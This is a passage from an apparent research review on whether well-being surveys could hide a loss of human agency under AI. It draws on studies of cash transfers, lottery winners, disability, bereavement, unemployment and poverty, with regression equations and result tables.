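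Gains in mental health also faded. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that stress fell by almost a tenth of a standard deviation in the first year, but that this gain had disappeared by the second. Averaged over the three years, with more weight on the later ones, the data rule out any improvement in mental health larger than 0.028 standard deviations. Food security also improved a great deal in the first year, then returned to the control group's level.

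Vivalt and colleagues see the pattern in well-being as consistent with the hedonic treadmill. But the gain in food security also faded, which points to another explanation, because adaptation does not change whether people have enough food. Recipients spent almost all of the money as it arrived. Miller and colleagues note that recipients paid more in rent and debt each month without building up much wealth, and that these commitments may have become a worry as the last payment approached. Some of the lost gain in well-being may therefore reflect new financial pressure rather than adaptation.

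The Swedish results make the fading less surprising. Three years of payments add up to $36,000. If recipients treat this as a one-off sum, the Swedish estimate predicts a rise in life satisfaction of about 0.013 standard deviations, which a survey of 3,000 people could not detect. If they treat it as a permanent 40% rise in income, the predicted rise is about 0.13, which the trial should have detected. The payments were large enough to change people's lives for a while, but everyone knew they would end. In the Swedish study, players who won lump sums showed a clear gain, but those who won monthly payments did not. This difference may be due to chance, because the researchers ran 20 such comparisons.

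OpenResearch's *How does unconditional cash affect health?* describes the money as giving people "increased agency to decide how to prioritize their needs". On that view, recipients had more personal control for three years, but the money raised their reported well-being for only one. This is a reason to doubt that well-being questions track personal control closely, but it is not proof, because people may adapt faster to a gain in control than to a loss, and control was only one of several things the money changed.

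### Cash transfers in poorer countries

The same amount of money changes living standards much more in a poor country, so its effects should be larger there. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) combined 45 studies covering 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. After two years on average, people who had received cash scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on subjective well-being and 0.07 higher on mental health than people who had not. Both effects were statistically significant, and larger transfers had larger effects. If a standard deviation is about two points on a 0 to 10 scale, as it was in Sweden, the gain in subjective well-being is about a quarter of a point.

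Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, analysed 114 studies of 73 programmes that attached no conditions to the money, and also found gains in psychological well-being, along with gains in food, income, assets and schooling. Romero et al. (2021) found that transfers raised psychological well-being by an average of 0.115 standard deviations in poorer countries and 0.067 in rich ones. Part of this gap arises because programmes in poorer countries more often use the most effective kinds of transfer.

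If money raised well-being only by making people feel better off than their neighbours, cash transfers should make the neighbours of recipients feel worse. In an earlier version of their review, McGuire and colleagues reported that two studies had found such harm, but that the average effect on people who received nothing was close to zero. This suggests that much of the gain in poor communities comes from what the money buys. Nobody yet knows whether these gains last as long as the Swedish ones, and McGuire and colleagues called for more research on effects after five years or more.

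### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones in any given year, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier between 1946 and 1970, although their incomes had risen. This is called the Easterlin paradox. Over the roughly seven decades to 2014, average happiness in the United States stayed level or fell slightly while real incomes more than tripled. Easterlin has extended the claim to other rich countries, developing countries and countries that moved from socialism to capitalism.

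There are three main explanations. People may adapt to higher incomes. They may judge their income by comparing it with other people's, so that nobody gains when everyone gets richer. Or they may come to require a better life before they rate it a 7, which would hide a real improvement.

Di Tella and colleagues used their German results to estimate how much adaptation could explain. American output per person grew 2.83-fold between 1946 and 1998. For that growth, their figures predict a rise of 0.21 points on a 0 to 10 scale without adaptation and 0.08 points with it, which is small enough to be lost in ordinary survey fluctuations. The Swedish lottery estimate predicts a rise of about 0.76 points, which surveys should have detected. So if the Swedish figure is right for individuals, something must have cancelled most of the gain for the country as a whole. Comparison with others is an obvious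 candidate, but Lindqvist and colleagues point out that their study can't test this, because a prize makes the winner richer both in absolute terms and relative to everyone else.

The main dispute is over whether average happiness really stays flat as incomes grow. In 2008 the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued that happiness does rise with economic growth. Japan had been a favourite example of the paradox because its average satisfaction seemed not to change while incomes rose five-fold between 1958 and 1987. Stevenson and Wolfers showed that the wording of the Japanese survey questions had changed, and that satisfaction and output rose together within the periods when the wording stayed the same. The American trend is also less surprising given that incomes near the top have grown much faster than those of the typical household, whose gains were therefore smaller than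 the national average.

Easterlin replied that his critics confuse short-run movements with long-run trends. Happiness and income fall together in a recession and rise together in the recovery. A researcher whose data start in a slump and end in a boom will therefore find that happiness rises with income, even if happiness returns to the same level in every boom. The disagreement depends on how many years of data are needed to show a long-run trend, and few countries have surveys that have used the same question for long enough to satisfy both sides.

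Whether a country is already rich also seems to matter. In *Happiness Adaptation to Income beyond "Basic Needs"*, Di Tella and MacCulloch compared nations in 2005 and found that 45 years of growth had made the richer half no happier than their 1960s standard of living already had. For the poorer half, they could not reject the possibility that growth was still bringing as much happiness as before. More recent evidence from rich countries does not suggest that prosperity alone keeps average well-being up. A 2025 paper by Jean Twenge and David Blanchflower, whose summary is reprinted in National Affairs' *Mental Healthy*, reports falling life satisfaction and happiness among young adults in six English-speaking countries.

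The long-run effect of growth on reported well-being in rich countries is thus either small or zero, and researchers dispute which. But the average would also stay flat if rising incomes had raised people's answers while some other change lowered them. The paradox does not rule this out, because it concerns only the net change.

### Lottery winners who keep working

Most lottery winners keep working. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that between 85% and 89% of winners in several American and Swedish studies kept working, in the same job or another. The average prize, in 2026 dollars, ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones. In that American study, the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average.

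The Swedish figure is less surprising than the American one. A prize of $400,000 spread over 20 years gives about $24,000 a year, half the median household income in Lindqvist and colleagues' sample, so many Swedish winners still needed a wage to live as before. Most of the American winners chose to keep working even though they could have lived as before without a wage. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or their job was psychologically rewarding, and older winners were more likely to retire.

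Lottery winners used the money to gain more say over their time. Many in Sweden took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. Participants in the American guaranteed-income trial made a similar but smaller change, working one to two hours less a week, and leisure increased more than any other use of their time. So people value free time as well as work, and winners seem to want to be able to choose between them.

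Lottery studies can tell us only a limited amount about a world in which AI takes over most work. Winners received money while keeping their jobs, their colleagues and the option of quitting, and part of their lasting gain in life satisfaction may come from the extra freedom. People who received the same amount because nobody needed their labour could not choose whether to keep working, and no lottery study measures how satisfied they would be. Chan and colleagues conclude that cash transfers alone may not sustain well-being, because work provides benefits other than income and people who depend on payments may lose agency.

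### How much of a loss income could hide

Suppose a loss of influence permanently lowers average life satisfaction by 0.5 points. The table shows roughly how much incomes would have to grow to cancel this fall, using the coefficients above from Lindqvist and colleagues and Di Tella and colleagues.

| Estimate | Gain when income doubles | Growth in income needed to cancel a 0.5-point fall |
|---|---|---|
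| Swedish lottery players, 5 to 22 years after the win | 0.50 points | 2-fold |
| German panel, first year | 0.16 points | 9-fold |
| German panel, long run, with three earlier years of income | 0.10 points | 36-fold |
| German panel, long run, with four earlier years of income | 0.06 points | about 500-fold |

By the Swedish estimate, 2% annual growth would take about 35 years to hide the loss, and 10% growth would take about seven. By the long-run German estimates, no realistic growth could hide it. The Swedish figure is the better measure of what money does for one person, but it probably overstates the effect of national growth, because lottery winners become richer than their neighbours, which doesn't happen when everyone's income rises together. If the Easterlin paradox holds, shared growth would not hide the loss at all in the long run.

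Rising incomes could therefore hide a small or slow loss of agency more easily than a large or sudden one. On the Swedish estimate, growth of 2% a year would offset a decline of at most 0.14 points per decade. A faster boom driven by AI could offset more, but only if ordinary households received the income. If people adapted to the money but not to the loss, the average would hold steady during the boom and start to fall when growth slowed.

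Extra income would also hide a loss of agency better in some survey answers than in others. In Sweden, lottery winnings raised people's satisfaction with their finances and, through this, with their lives as a whole, but hardly changed their happiness or mental health. If losing control made people anxious or low, extra income would do little to keep either of those scores up. Winning also left satisfaction with society unchanged, so answers to a separate question about society could show a decline that rising incomes had hidden in overall life satisfaction.

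## Disability, illness and bereavement

Disability takes away some of a person's control over daily life, including where they can go and how they can earn a living. The loss lasts as long as the condition does, so lasting disability is a good test of whether well-being scores can recover while circumstances do not. Two research teams ran this test on the same national surveys and disagreed about the result.

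### Two conclusions from the same surveys

In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used panel studies from Germany and Britain to follow people from before they became disabled until years afterwards. The German group had 679 people, with about seven years of answers both before and after the onset of disability. The British group had 272 people, with about three and a half years of answers before and five after. Life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and then hardly recovered.

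The economists Oswald and Powdthavee, working independently on the same panels, estimated that people recover about half of the initial drop after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one.

Their main data are British and cover 1996 to 2004. They counted as disabled anyone who described their situation as long-term sick or disabled, which in practice meant being unable to work. They classed these people as moderately disabled if they could do housework, climb stairs, get dressed and walk for at least ten minutes, and as severely disabled if they were unable to do one or more of these. The severe group was about five times larger.

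On a scale from 1 to 7, the average life satisfaction of people without a disability was 5.28. It was 4.69 for the moderately disabled and 4.05 for the severely disabled. These averages can't show whether anyone adapted, because they combine people in their first year of disability with people who have been disabled for many years. Oswald and Powdthavee therefore added the time each person had already spent disabled:

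S = a + b·D + c·P + d·(D × P) + other influences

S is life satisfaction. D is 1 if the person is disabled this year and 0 if not. P is the share of the previous three years that the person spent disabled, so it can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The other influences include age, income and marital status. The number b is the effect of disability in its first year, and c is the effect of past disability on people who are no longer disabled. If people adapt, d is positive, because past disability then softens the effect of current disability.

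For severe disability, the fixed-effects estimates are −0.600 for b, −0.055 for c and 0.249 for d. A newly disabled person therefore loses 0.60 points, while someone who has also been disabled for all of the previous three years loses about 0.41 points (0.600 + 0.055 − 0.249), roughly a third less. For moderate disability, the loss shrinks from 0.41 points to 0.20.

The result is very different in a random-effects model, which uses differences between people as well as changes within each person. The table shows the effect on life satisfaction under both models.

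| Previous years disabled (of the last three) | Moderate, fixed effects | Severe, fixed effects | Moderate, random effects | Severe, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.41 | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.96 |
| 1 | −0.34 | −0.54 | −0.67 | −0.99 |
| 2 | −0.27 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −1.02 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.41 | −0.77 | −1.06 |

Well-being recovers in the fixed-effects estimates but declines slightly in the random-effects estimates. The estimated change is the same size each year because the equation gives every past year equal weight.

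### Why the models disagree

Suppose a man has always rated his life at 4 on the 7-point scale. After he becomes disabled, his rating falls to 3 and then rises to 3.5. A fixed-effects estimate compares him with his own earlier answers and shows that he has recovered half of his loss. A model that also compares him with other people, who average more than 5, includes part of that large gap in its estimate of the effect of disability, although most of the gap existed before he became disabled.

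In the British data, Oswald and Powdthavee tracked 61 people who became disabled and stayed so for at least two more years. Their average satisfaction was about 4.8 in the two years before the onset, 3.7 in the year of the onset and 4.1 two years later. It was below the national average even before the onset, perhaps because many were already ill. The fixed-effects estimate handles this lower starting point better than the raw averages do. The rise from 3.7 to 4.1 is not statistically significant, so the raw data alone can't show whether people adapt.

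Oswald and Powdthavee suggest that Lucas found little adaptation because he used multilevel models. These estimate a separate path for each person while drawing on the average across everyone, which makes them closer to random effects. This could be part of the explanation, but Oswald and Powdthavee also found adaptation when they fitted a multilevel model to 248 Germans who became disabled during the survey. They concede that they can't be certain why the two studies differ.

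Differences in who the studies included may matter as much. Lucas kept only people who stayed disabled for as long as the survey followed them. Oswald and Powdthavee also included people who moved in and out of disability, whose conditions may have been milder. However, Replication Index points out that many of the people in Lucas's study were older adults whose health was failing, some of them in the decline that precedes death. Their satisfaction may have stayed low because their health kept getting worse, in which case the study is weak evidence of how people respond to a single loss that doesn't worsen.

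The estimated recovery also depends on the sample. When Oswald and Powdthavee used only people who had answered in every year, recovery rose to more than 60% for severe disability and about 90% for moderate disability. In the full sample, the coefficient for adaptation to moderate disability is not quite statistically significant. The figures of 50% and 30% are therefore rough, and Oswald and Powdthavee call them illustrative.

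### Later evidence

*The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being* (Jones, Mavromaras and colleagues, 2018) is the best later test. It used data on about 12,600 people of working age in Australia between 2001 and 2013. Its fixed-effects models estimated a separate effect for each year from three years before the onset of a disability to ten years after it. Among people who became disabled and stayed so, life satisfaction fell by about 0.9 points on a 0 to 10 scale and showed no sign of recovery over the next ten years. Fixed-effects models therefore do not always show adaptation, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the dispute.

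Jones and colleagues also divided 2,191 people who became disabled by how long the disability lasted and how much it limited their work.

| Type of disability | Share of people | Effect on life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reported only once | 30% | Lower in the year of onset only |
| Reported two or three times | 28% | Largest at onset, smaller but lasting for most later years |
| Reported four or more times, not severe | 18% | Clearly lower in the year of onset only |
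| Reported four or more times, severe | 23% | About 0.6 points lower, with no recovery after ten years |

People in the third row still had a disability years later, but their life satisfaction had recovered, unlike that of people in the fourth row. Similarly, Jones and colleagues report that in an earlier British study by Powdthavee, people adapted fully to mild disability within three years but only partly to severe disability. German studies by Pagán-Rodríguez found that men's overall life satisfaction recovered completely, but their satisfaction with their health recovered only partly.

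Severity may not be an independent cause of these differences, because people rated it themselves. Someone who has adapted to a bad back may say that it hardly limits her work, while someone with an equally bad back who is still miserable may say that it limits her a great deal. Sorting people by their later ratings would then put those who adapted in the mild group and those who did not in the severe group. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that severity ratings may partly reflect the effects of the disability.

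Questions about particular parts of life show losses more clearly than the overall question does. Among Australians who stayed disabled, satisfaction with health fell by 2.5 points and stayed low. Satisfaction with job opportunities kept falling, to 2 points below its earlier level after five years. Satisfaction with finances fell by 0.9 points but had recovered by the ninth year, possibly because of government support or other earners in the household. Satisfaction with free time rose by 1.2 points at first, since many had stopped working. People also felt less safe and less part of their community, and neither feeling recovered.

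When people's disabilities ended, they became more satisfied with their health, jobs and finances, but their overall life satisfaction did not rise significantly. Jones and colleagues call this a puzzle, though families given new houses in the Latin American experiment showed a similar pattern.

Averages also hide differences between people. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) tracked 307 people who became disabled over a four-year period. After four years of disability, moderately agreeable people scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on life satisfaction than moderately disagreeable ones. That gap is about as large as Oswald and Powdthavee's fixed-effects estimate of the lasting effect of severe disability.

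### Dialysis patients and what healthy people expect

A patient may judge her life favourably while feeling bad for much of the day. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) measured the feelings themselves, in a study of 49 people with kidney failure who were receiving haemodialysis. In this treatment a machine filters the patient's blood, usually for about three hours three times a week. Patients must also follow a strict diet and limit what they drink. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and a similar age and education.

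For a week, the patients and the healthy people carried handheld computers that beeped at random moments during the day, about once every 90 minutes to two hours. Each time, they rated their mood just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups also reported similar amounts of happiness, worry, anger, pain and tiredness, although the patients rated their health far worse.

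The researchers then asked the healthy people to imagine being on dialysis for at least a year and to estimate their mood. Their guesses averaged −0.38, below neutral and more than a point below what the patients reported. Patients misjudged the effect of the illness too. They thought they would average 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, but the healthy people averaged 0.83.

This is strong evidence that outsiders overestimate the misery of illness, but weaker evidence that patients adapt completely. Like the study of lottery winners and accident victims, it did not measure people's moods beforehand, and its sample was small enough that it could have missed a modest loss. The 0.13-point difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, a little less than the lasting effect of severe disability in the British data.

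Newer studies have sampled dialysis patients' days in more detail. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue* collected ratings from 156 patients by automated telephone calls four times a day for a week. Many reported worse mood and more fatigue after a treatment than at similar times on other days. *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease*, which comes from the same trial, also found more severe symptoms on treatment days. Adaptation has not removed the difference between treatment days and other days, but this does not contradict Riis and colleagues, because a patient can have three bad afternoons a week and still have a fairly normal average mood.

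The gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings had been known since 1978, when Sackett and Torrance asked both groups to rate life on dialysis from 0 to 1. According to Riis and colleagues, patients in that study rated their own quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people estimated it at 0.39. Similar gaps have since appeared for other serious conditions. One explanation is that healthy people think only about what the illness would change and forget the meals, friends and television that would stay the same. Another is that patients exaggerate, perhaps to avoid seeming to complain, but Riis and colleagues found no sign of this. Patients' memories of their week matched the moods they had recorded, while healthy people remembered their week as worse than it had been.

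The same mistake could affect predictions about losing control. People who imagine a society run by AI systems may focus on the loss itself and forget how much of an ordinary day would stay the same. Their fear would then be a poor guide to how they would feel, but it could still be a reasonable response to the loss, because people care about more than their mood.

### Widowhood

Recovery after the death of a spouse can't be a return to the old circumstances, although some people find a new partner. Researchers disagree about how life satisfaction changes after widowhood, much as they do about disability. Lucas's review *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* lists the death of a spouse among the events that bring lasting changes. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, estimated the effect of widowhood year by year in the German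 panel, before and after the death, and could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt completely. This is weak evidence of complete adaptation if few widowed people remain in the survey for many years.

The choice of baseline and the effect of ageing, which complicated the marriage studies, can also distort results for widowhood. If a husband is ill for two years before he dies, a researcher who uses his wife's life satisfaction in those years as the baseline will conclude that she has fully recovered when she has only returned to an already lowered level. If life satisfaction tends to fall in old age anyway, a widow who is less satisfied at 80 than she was at 72 may have recovered from the death, and the difference may be due to ageing.

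Choosing between random and fixed effects matters less for widowhood than for disability. In Oswald and Powdthavee's British estimates, widowed people score 0.35 points lower than married people on the 7-point scale under both models. The gap for divorced people shrinks from 0.47 to 0.29 with fixed effects, probably because people who are already less satisfied are more likely to divorce. A partner's death depends less on the survivor's temperament. The widowhood estimates average over all the years since the death, so they show that widowhood lowers life satisfaction but not how long the effect lasts.

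An average path can also be one that few people follow. Agahi, Augustsson and colleagues (2024), in *Psychosocial resilience surrounding age-typical losses among older adults in Sweden*, followed 450 people who, after the age of 60, lost a partner, their vision or the ability to walk 100 metres without difficulty. A statistical model sorted them into four groups according to how their life satisfaction changed over time. In the largest group, 46% of the sample, satisfaction declined steadily and the loss seemed to make no difference to the decline. Satisfaction fell and did not recover in another 24%, recovered slowly in 16% and recovered quickly in 14%.

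Agahi and colleagues conclude that only about a third of the sample was resilient, meaning that their life satisfaction returned to its earlier level. The share that recovered is 55% if we leave out people whose decline seemed unrelated to the loss. According to the group sizes in the study, recovery was somewhat more common after losing a partner (32%) than after losing mobility (26%) or vision (22%). The method probably exaggerates how distinct the groups are, because it assumes that everyone in a group follows the same path. The interviews were also years apart, so someone who grieved deeply for a year could appear never to have reacted.

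People who recovered had reported a stronger sense of control over their lives and fewer mental health problems before the loss, and they saw more of their friends afterwards. If a sense of control helps people recover from other losses, a population that had lost it might cope worse with bereavement and illness. Part of the harm would then show up in surveys as slower recovery from ordinary misfortunes. But the Swedish study can't show that control was the cause, since people in better mental health may feel more in control.

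### What recovers

Some recovery in well-being comes from regaining function. Oswald and Powdthavee give the example of blind people who learn Braille and then report higher satisfaction. They still can't see, but they can read again, so their higher scores reflect the return of some of the agency they lost. A worker who finds a way round the software that sets her tasks has also regained some agency, unlike one who has merely stopped minding the software.

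The dialysis patients still depended on a machine but felt much like healthy people at most moments, so mood can recover without function. According to Replication Index, the psychologist Kathleen Bogart found in 2014 that people born with a disability that limits their mobility were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired one later, no matter how long ago they acquired it. Adaptation alone does not explain this, since those who had lived with a disability for decades should have caught up. Goals can also change, and this may explain the difference. Replication Index suggests that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, while others have to revise the ideals they had before, and some never finish. A keen runner who loses a leg may need to find something else she cares about as much as running.

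Surveys could therefore stop detecting a slow loss of collective influence even if no one adapted to it. People who remember having influence might stay dissatisfied all their lives, but people born later would never have built their hopes around it, so average life satisfaction would recover as one generation replaced another. This is an extrapolation from disability, and people born into a society without influence might still want it if they could see others who had it.

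People may also judge their lives by a lower standard than before, which would raise their answers even if they felt no better.

None of these kinds of recovery shows that people no longer want back what they lost. The dialysis patients in the 1978 study rated their lives higher than outsiders did, but their rating was still low, at 0.56 out of 1. The patients in Riis and colleagues' study believed they would have been happier if they had never been ill. Riis and colleagues consider this belief mistaken, since the patients' moods were already close to normal, but they grant that people care about meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with mood. A patient could be wrong about how much happier a new kidney would make her and still have good reason to want one.

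Oswald and Powdthavee suggest that a judge could set compensation for an injury at the sum needed to bring the victim's well-being back to its earlier level. That sum shrinks as the victim adapts, so someone who adapted completely would need no further payment for her unhappiness, even if she still could not walk. A government that used life satisfaction to value lost influence would likewise conclude that it owed nothing to citizens who had got used to having no say.

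## Unemployment, poverty and pain: losses that keep hurting

Unemployment is the best-documented loss that people do not seem to get used to. In the German panel, widowed people had largely recovered after about two years, but men who stayed unemployed were still much less satisfied with their lives after five. Poverty has a similar effect. Whether life satisfaction would also stay low after a loss of control depends on what keeps it low in these cases. Plausible explanations are lost status, renewed attention, uncertainty and lost control.

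### Unemployment year by year

Clark and colleagues studied unemployment with the same method they used for widowhood. They had over 130,000 answers to the life satisfaction question that the German panel asks every year, from 1984 to 2003. In their equation, each year since a person became unemployed has its own coefficient:

S = a + b·X + h0·U0 + h1·U1 + h2·U2 + h3·U3 + h4·U4 + h5·U5 + e

S is life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and a is the person's usual level, which makes this a fixed-effects estimate. X stands for other circumstances, such as age, health, income and marital status, and e is noise. U0 is 1 if the person became unemployed within the past year and is still unemployed, and 0 otherwise. U1 is 1 for people who became unemployed one to two years ago and still are, and so on up to U5, for five years or more. For someone in her third year of unemployment, U2 is 1 and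 the other U terms are 0, so h2 is the effect of unemployment on her satisfaction in that year.

The six h's will be about the same if people do not adapt, and the later ones will be closer to zero if they do. Unlike Oswald and Powdthavee's equation for disability, this one can also detect a quick recovery or a relapse. Anyone who finds a job leaves all six groups, so the boost from a new job can't be mistaken for adaptation.

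The table shows the results, along with those for layoffs, meaning that someone left a job because of dismissal or a plant closure.

| Time since the event | Men still unemployed | Women still unemployed | Men after a layoff | Women after a layoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | −0.34 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2–3 years | −0.59 | −0.34 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
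| 3–4 years | −0.67 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | −0.34 | −0.11 | 0.18 |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Men who stayed unemployed lost 0.76 points in the first year and were still 0.52 points down after five years or more. The difference between the two figures could easily be chance. Women lost less, and from the fifth year their loss was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Few people stay unemployed that long, so the figures for five years or more rest on only 70 answers from men and 33 from women, compared with more than 1,000 from each sex in the first year. The 95% confidence interval for the long-term change is roughly −0.90 to −0.14 for men and −0.68 to 0.39 for women. The men may therefore have recovered a good deal or not at all, and the women's estimate is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

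These coefficients also understate the effect of going from work to unemployment, because they compare unemployed people with people outside the labour force, such as students and homemakers. Working men scored 0.23 points higher than men outside the labour force, so a man who went from a job to unemployment lost about one point in the first year and was still down about three quarters of a point after five years or more. Working women scored almost the same as women outside the labour force.

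Lower household income does not account for the loss, since the equation holds income constant. Clark and colleagues also checked whether people who were unemployed at every yearly interview had worked in between. When they used only unbroken spells of unemployment, men still showed no adaptation, and women adapted after four years.

After a layoff, by contrast, men's satisfaction had recovered by the third year and women's by the second. The equation holds employment status constant, so these figures measure the effect of the layoff itself, apart from any unemployment that follows. A man who soon finds another job has a bad year or two. If he stays unemployed, he still seems to get over the layoff, but being unemployed continues to lower his satisfaction.

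Clark and colleagues also estimated satisfaction in each year before people became unemployed, which is why they call their method "lags and leads". Men who were still working but would become unemployed within a year were already 0.27 points less satisfied, and some of the drop was visible three to four years ahead. Women's satisfaction fell only in the final year, by 0.23 points. These people may have seen the loss coming, or their jobs may have been getting worse.

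### Poverty

Clark, D’Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, applied the same method to people who became poor. They used the German panel from 1985 to 2012, with almost 54,000 people, and counted someone as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. Among the 8,115 people whose first spell of poverty began during the survey, life satisfaction fell by about 0.2 to 0.3 points and stayed down however long they had been poor. The one exception was a partial recovery after five years among women who were 60 or older when they became poor, some of whom may have been recovering from the death of a husband.

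This seems to contradict Di Tella and colleagues' finding that Germans got used to changes in income. But many of those changes were small and they included both gains and losses, whereas people who became poor lost over 40% of their real income on average. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi found that people whose incomes fell without making them poor also did not adapt while their incomes stayed down, though the effect of poverty was about twice as large. If people get used to raises but not cuts, an AI boom that made most households richer and some much poorer could lower average life satisfaction for years, even if the gains in money outweighed the losses.

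Unemployment does not explain why poor people stayed dissatisfied, since fewer than 10% of those who became poor did so on losing a job. These were among the people whose satisfaction recovered most, probably because many of them found work again while remaining poor. Sinking deeper into poverty does not explain it either. Satisfaction was lower the deeper someone was in poverty, and a person on half the poverty-line income was about 0.35 points less satisfied than when not poor, but accounting for this did not change the pattern over time.

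Sen objected that deprived people may stop reporting low well-being, which some writers call the problem of the happy slave. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi conclude that Germany's poor are not happy slaves, and the evidence is good for people who become poor as adults. But their method leaves out anyone who was already poor when first interviewed, because nobody knows how long those people had been poor. These are the people Sen had in mind. People who have never had money may well answer differently from people who have just lost it, much as people born with a disability tend to be more satisfied than those who acquire one later.

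### Noise and pain

People who live with noise don't reliably get used to it, although most of us expect to. In a study published in 1982, the psychologist Neil Weinstein interviewed residents near a new American highway about four months after it opened and again a year later. The noise annoyed them just as much the second time, and they had become more pessimistic about ever adjusting to it. However, residents could stay annoyed by traffic without rating their lives as a whole any lower.

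Chronic pain lowers people's ratings of their lives. In 2014, the economists Paul McNamee and Silvia Mendolia found a large drop in Australian panel data, even when they compared the same people at different times. Like the averages for disability, this average can't show by itself whether the effect lasts. But there is reason to expect people to adapt less to pain than to most things, because long-lasting pain can make the nervous system more sensitive, so that a once harmless touch starts to hurt. This is the reverse of the fading sensitivity that Frederick and Loewenstein described.

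### Retiring from unemployment

Unemployed people usually have all four problems at once. They have lost the standing that comes with a job, and their relatives and the benefit office keep reminding them of it. They don't know whether they will ever work again, and nothing they do seems to help. To learn which of these problems keep unemployment painful, researchers need a case in which some end while others continue.

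In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) followed 696 Germans who had been unemployed for at least two years when they retired. They had no job before or after retiring, and their days presumably looked much the same. Yet their average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 within a year and stayed at about that level. Among 2,115 people who retired straight from a job, average life satisfaction hardly changed, from 7.17 before retirement to 7.16 after.

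Unemployed people had about 6% more income after they retired, but this explains little of their gain because, by the Swedish lottery estimate, that increase is worth about 0.04 points. With changes in health and income held constant, unemployed men gained about 0.4 points more than similar men who retired from a job. Women with no unemployment before their last spell had no measurable gain, but women who had been unemployed for a year or more before it gained about as much as the men.

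Hetschko and colleagues explain this with the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's theory of identity, in which people suffer when they fall short of what their society expects of someone in their position. Able-bodied people of working age are expected to have a job, but retired people aren't. An unemployed man of 59 falls short of that expectation. When he is retired at 62, it no longer applies to him, even though he has no more to do each day. On this account, his life satisfaction rises because he has regained his status. Lack of routine or company can't be the reason the long-term unemployed stay dissatisfied, because retirement gives them neither.

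The evidence from Hetschko and colleagues does not support their stronger claim that failing to meet the norm is solely responsible for the lasting loss. Retirement also ends job applications and rejections, and it replaces a benefit that the authorities may cut with a secure pension. People who had looked for work in the month before their last interview gained about 0.4 points more on retiring than people who hadn't, although that estimate is imprecise. This fits the idea that uncertainty causes some of the harm, as does Hetschko and colleagues' observation that people adapt better to a spouse's death, which is final, than to unemployment, which might end at any time. They suggest that hope keeps unemployed people unhappy, and that people recover once they have no reason to hope.

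Lost control explains these results least well. Nobody in the study regained the ability to find a job, and many did not choose when to retire. German rules obliged unemployed people on means-tested benefits to draw their pension as soon as they qualified, and 57% of the long-term unemployed first described themselves as retired at 61 or 62. In a later summary, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) report that the gain in satisfaction was even larger among people whose retirement was imposed on them. If lost control had kept their satisfaction low, an imposed retirement should not have raised it.

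Control does matter to people. People forced out of work by illness or an employer fare worse in retirement than those who choose to leave, and in a small German study from 1987, which Hetschko and colleagues cite, unemployed blue-collar workers who were still jobless two years later had lost some of their hope of controlling their lives. But control matters most when someone is trying to do something. The man of 59 wanted a job and couldn't get one. At 62 he still couldn't get one, but his life satisfaction had recovered because he no longer wanted one.

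If people lost their collective influence but still expected a say in how their country is run, they would resemble the unemployed, and their life satisfaction might stay down. If they came to see government as something that AI systems do, as naturally as pensioners leave work to the young, their reported life satisfaction could recover even if they regained no influence.

### When other people are out of work too

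The strength of the norm also varies from place to place, which allows another test. In 2003 Andrew Clark found that the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people in Britain narrows where unemployment is high. Chan and colleagues add that being out of work also hurts less when one's partner or other adults in the household are out of work too. Hetschko and colleagues report that other researchers have found the regional pattern in Australia, South Africa and Germany. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured the norm more directly, using regional support for a referendum proposal to cut unemployment benefits as a sign of a strong work ethic. Where the work ethic was weaker, unemployed people were closer in satisfaction to those with jobs.

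This is strong evidence for lost status, because the other explanations mostly predict the opposite. When many people in a town are looking for work, each of them has less chance of finding it, so their control over their situation is weaker and their future is less secure. They should be unhappier than unemployed people in a boom town, and they are less unhappy. (Hope could still be part of the story, if people in depressed towns give up sooner.)

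However, Chan and colleagues report that people who still have jobs can feel worse when others around them lose theirs, perhaps because they fear for their own or stay in bad jobs they would otherwise have left. The gap between employed and unemployed people can therefore narrow even as average life satisfaction falls. If AI took over jobs in one industry after another, life satisfaction might fall first among people who were still working.

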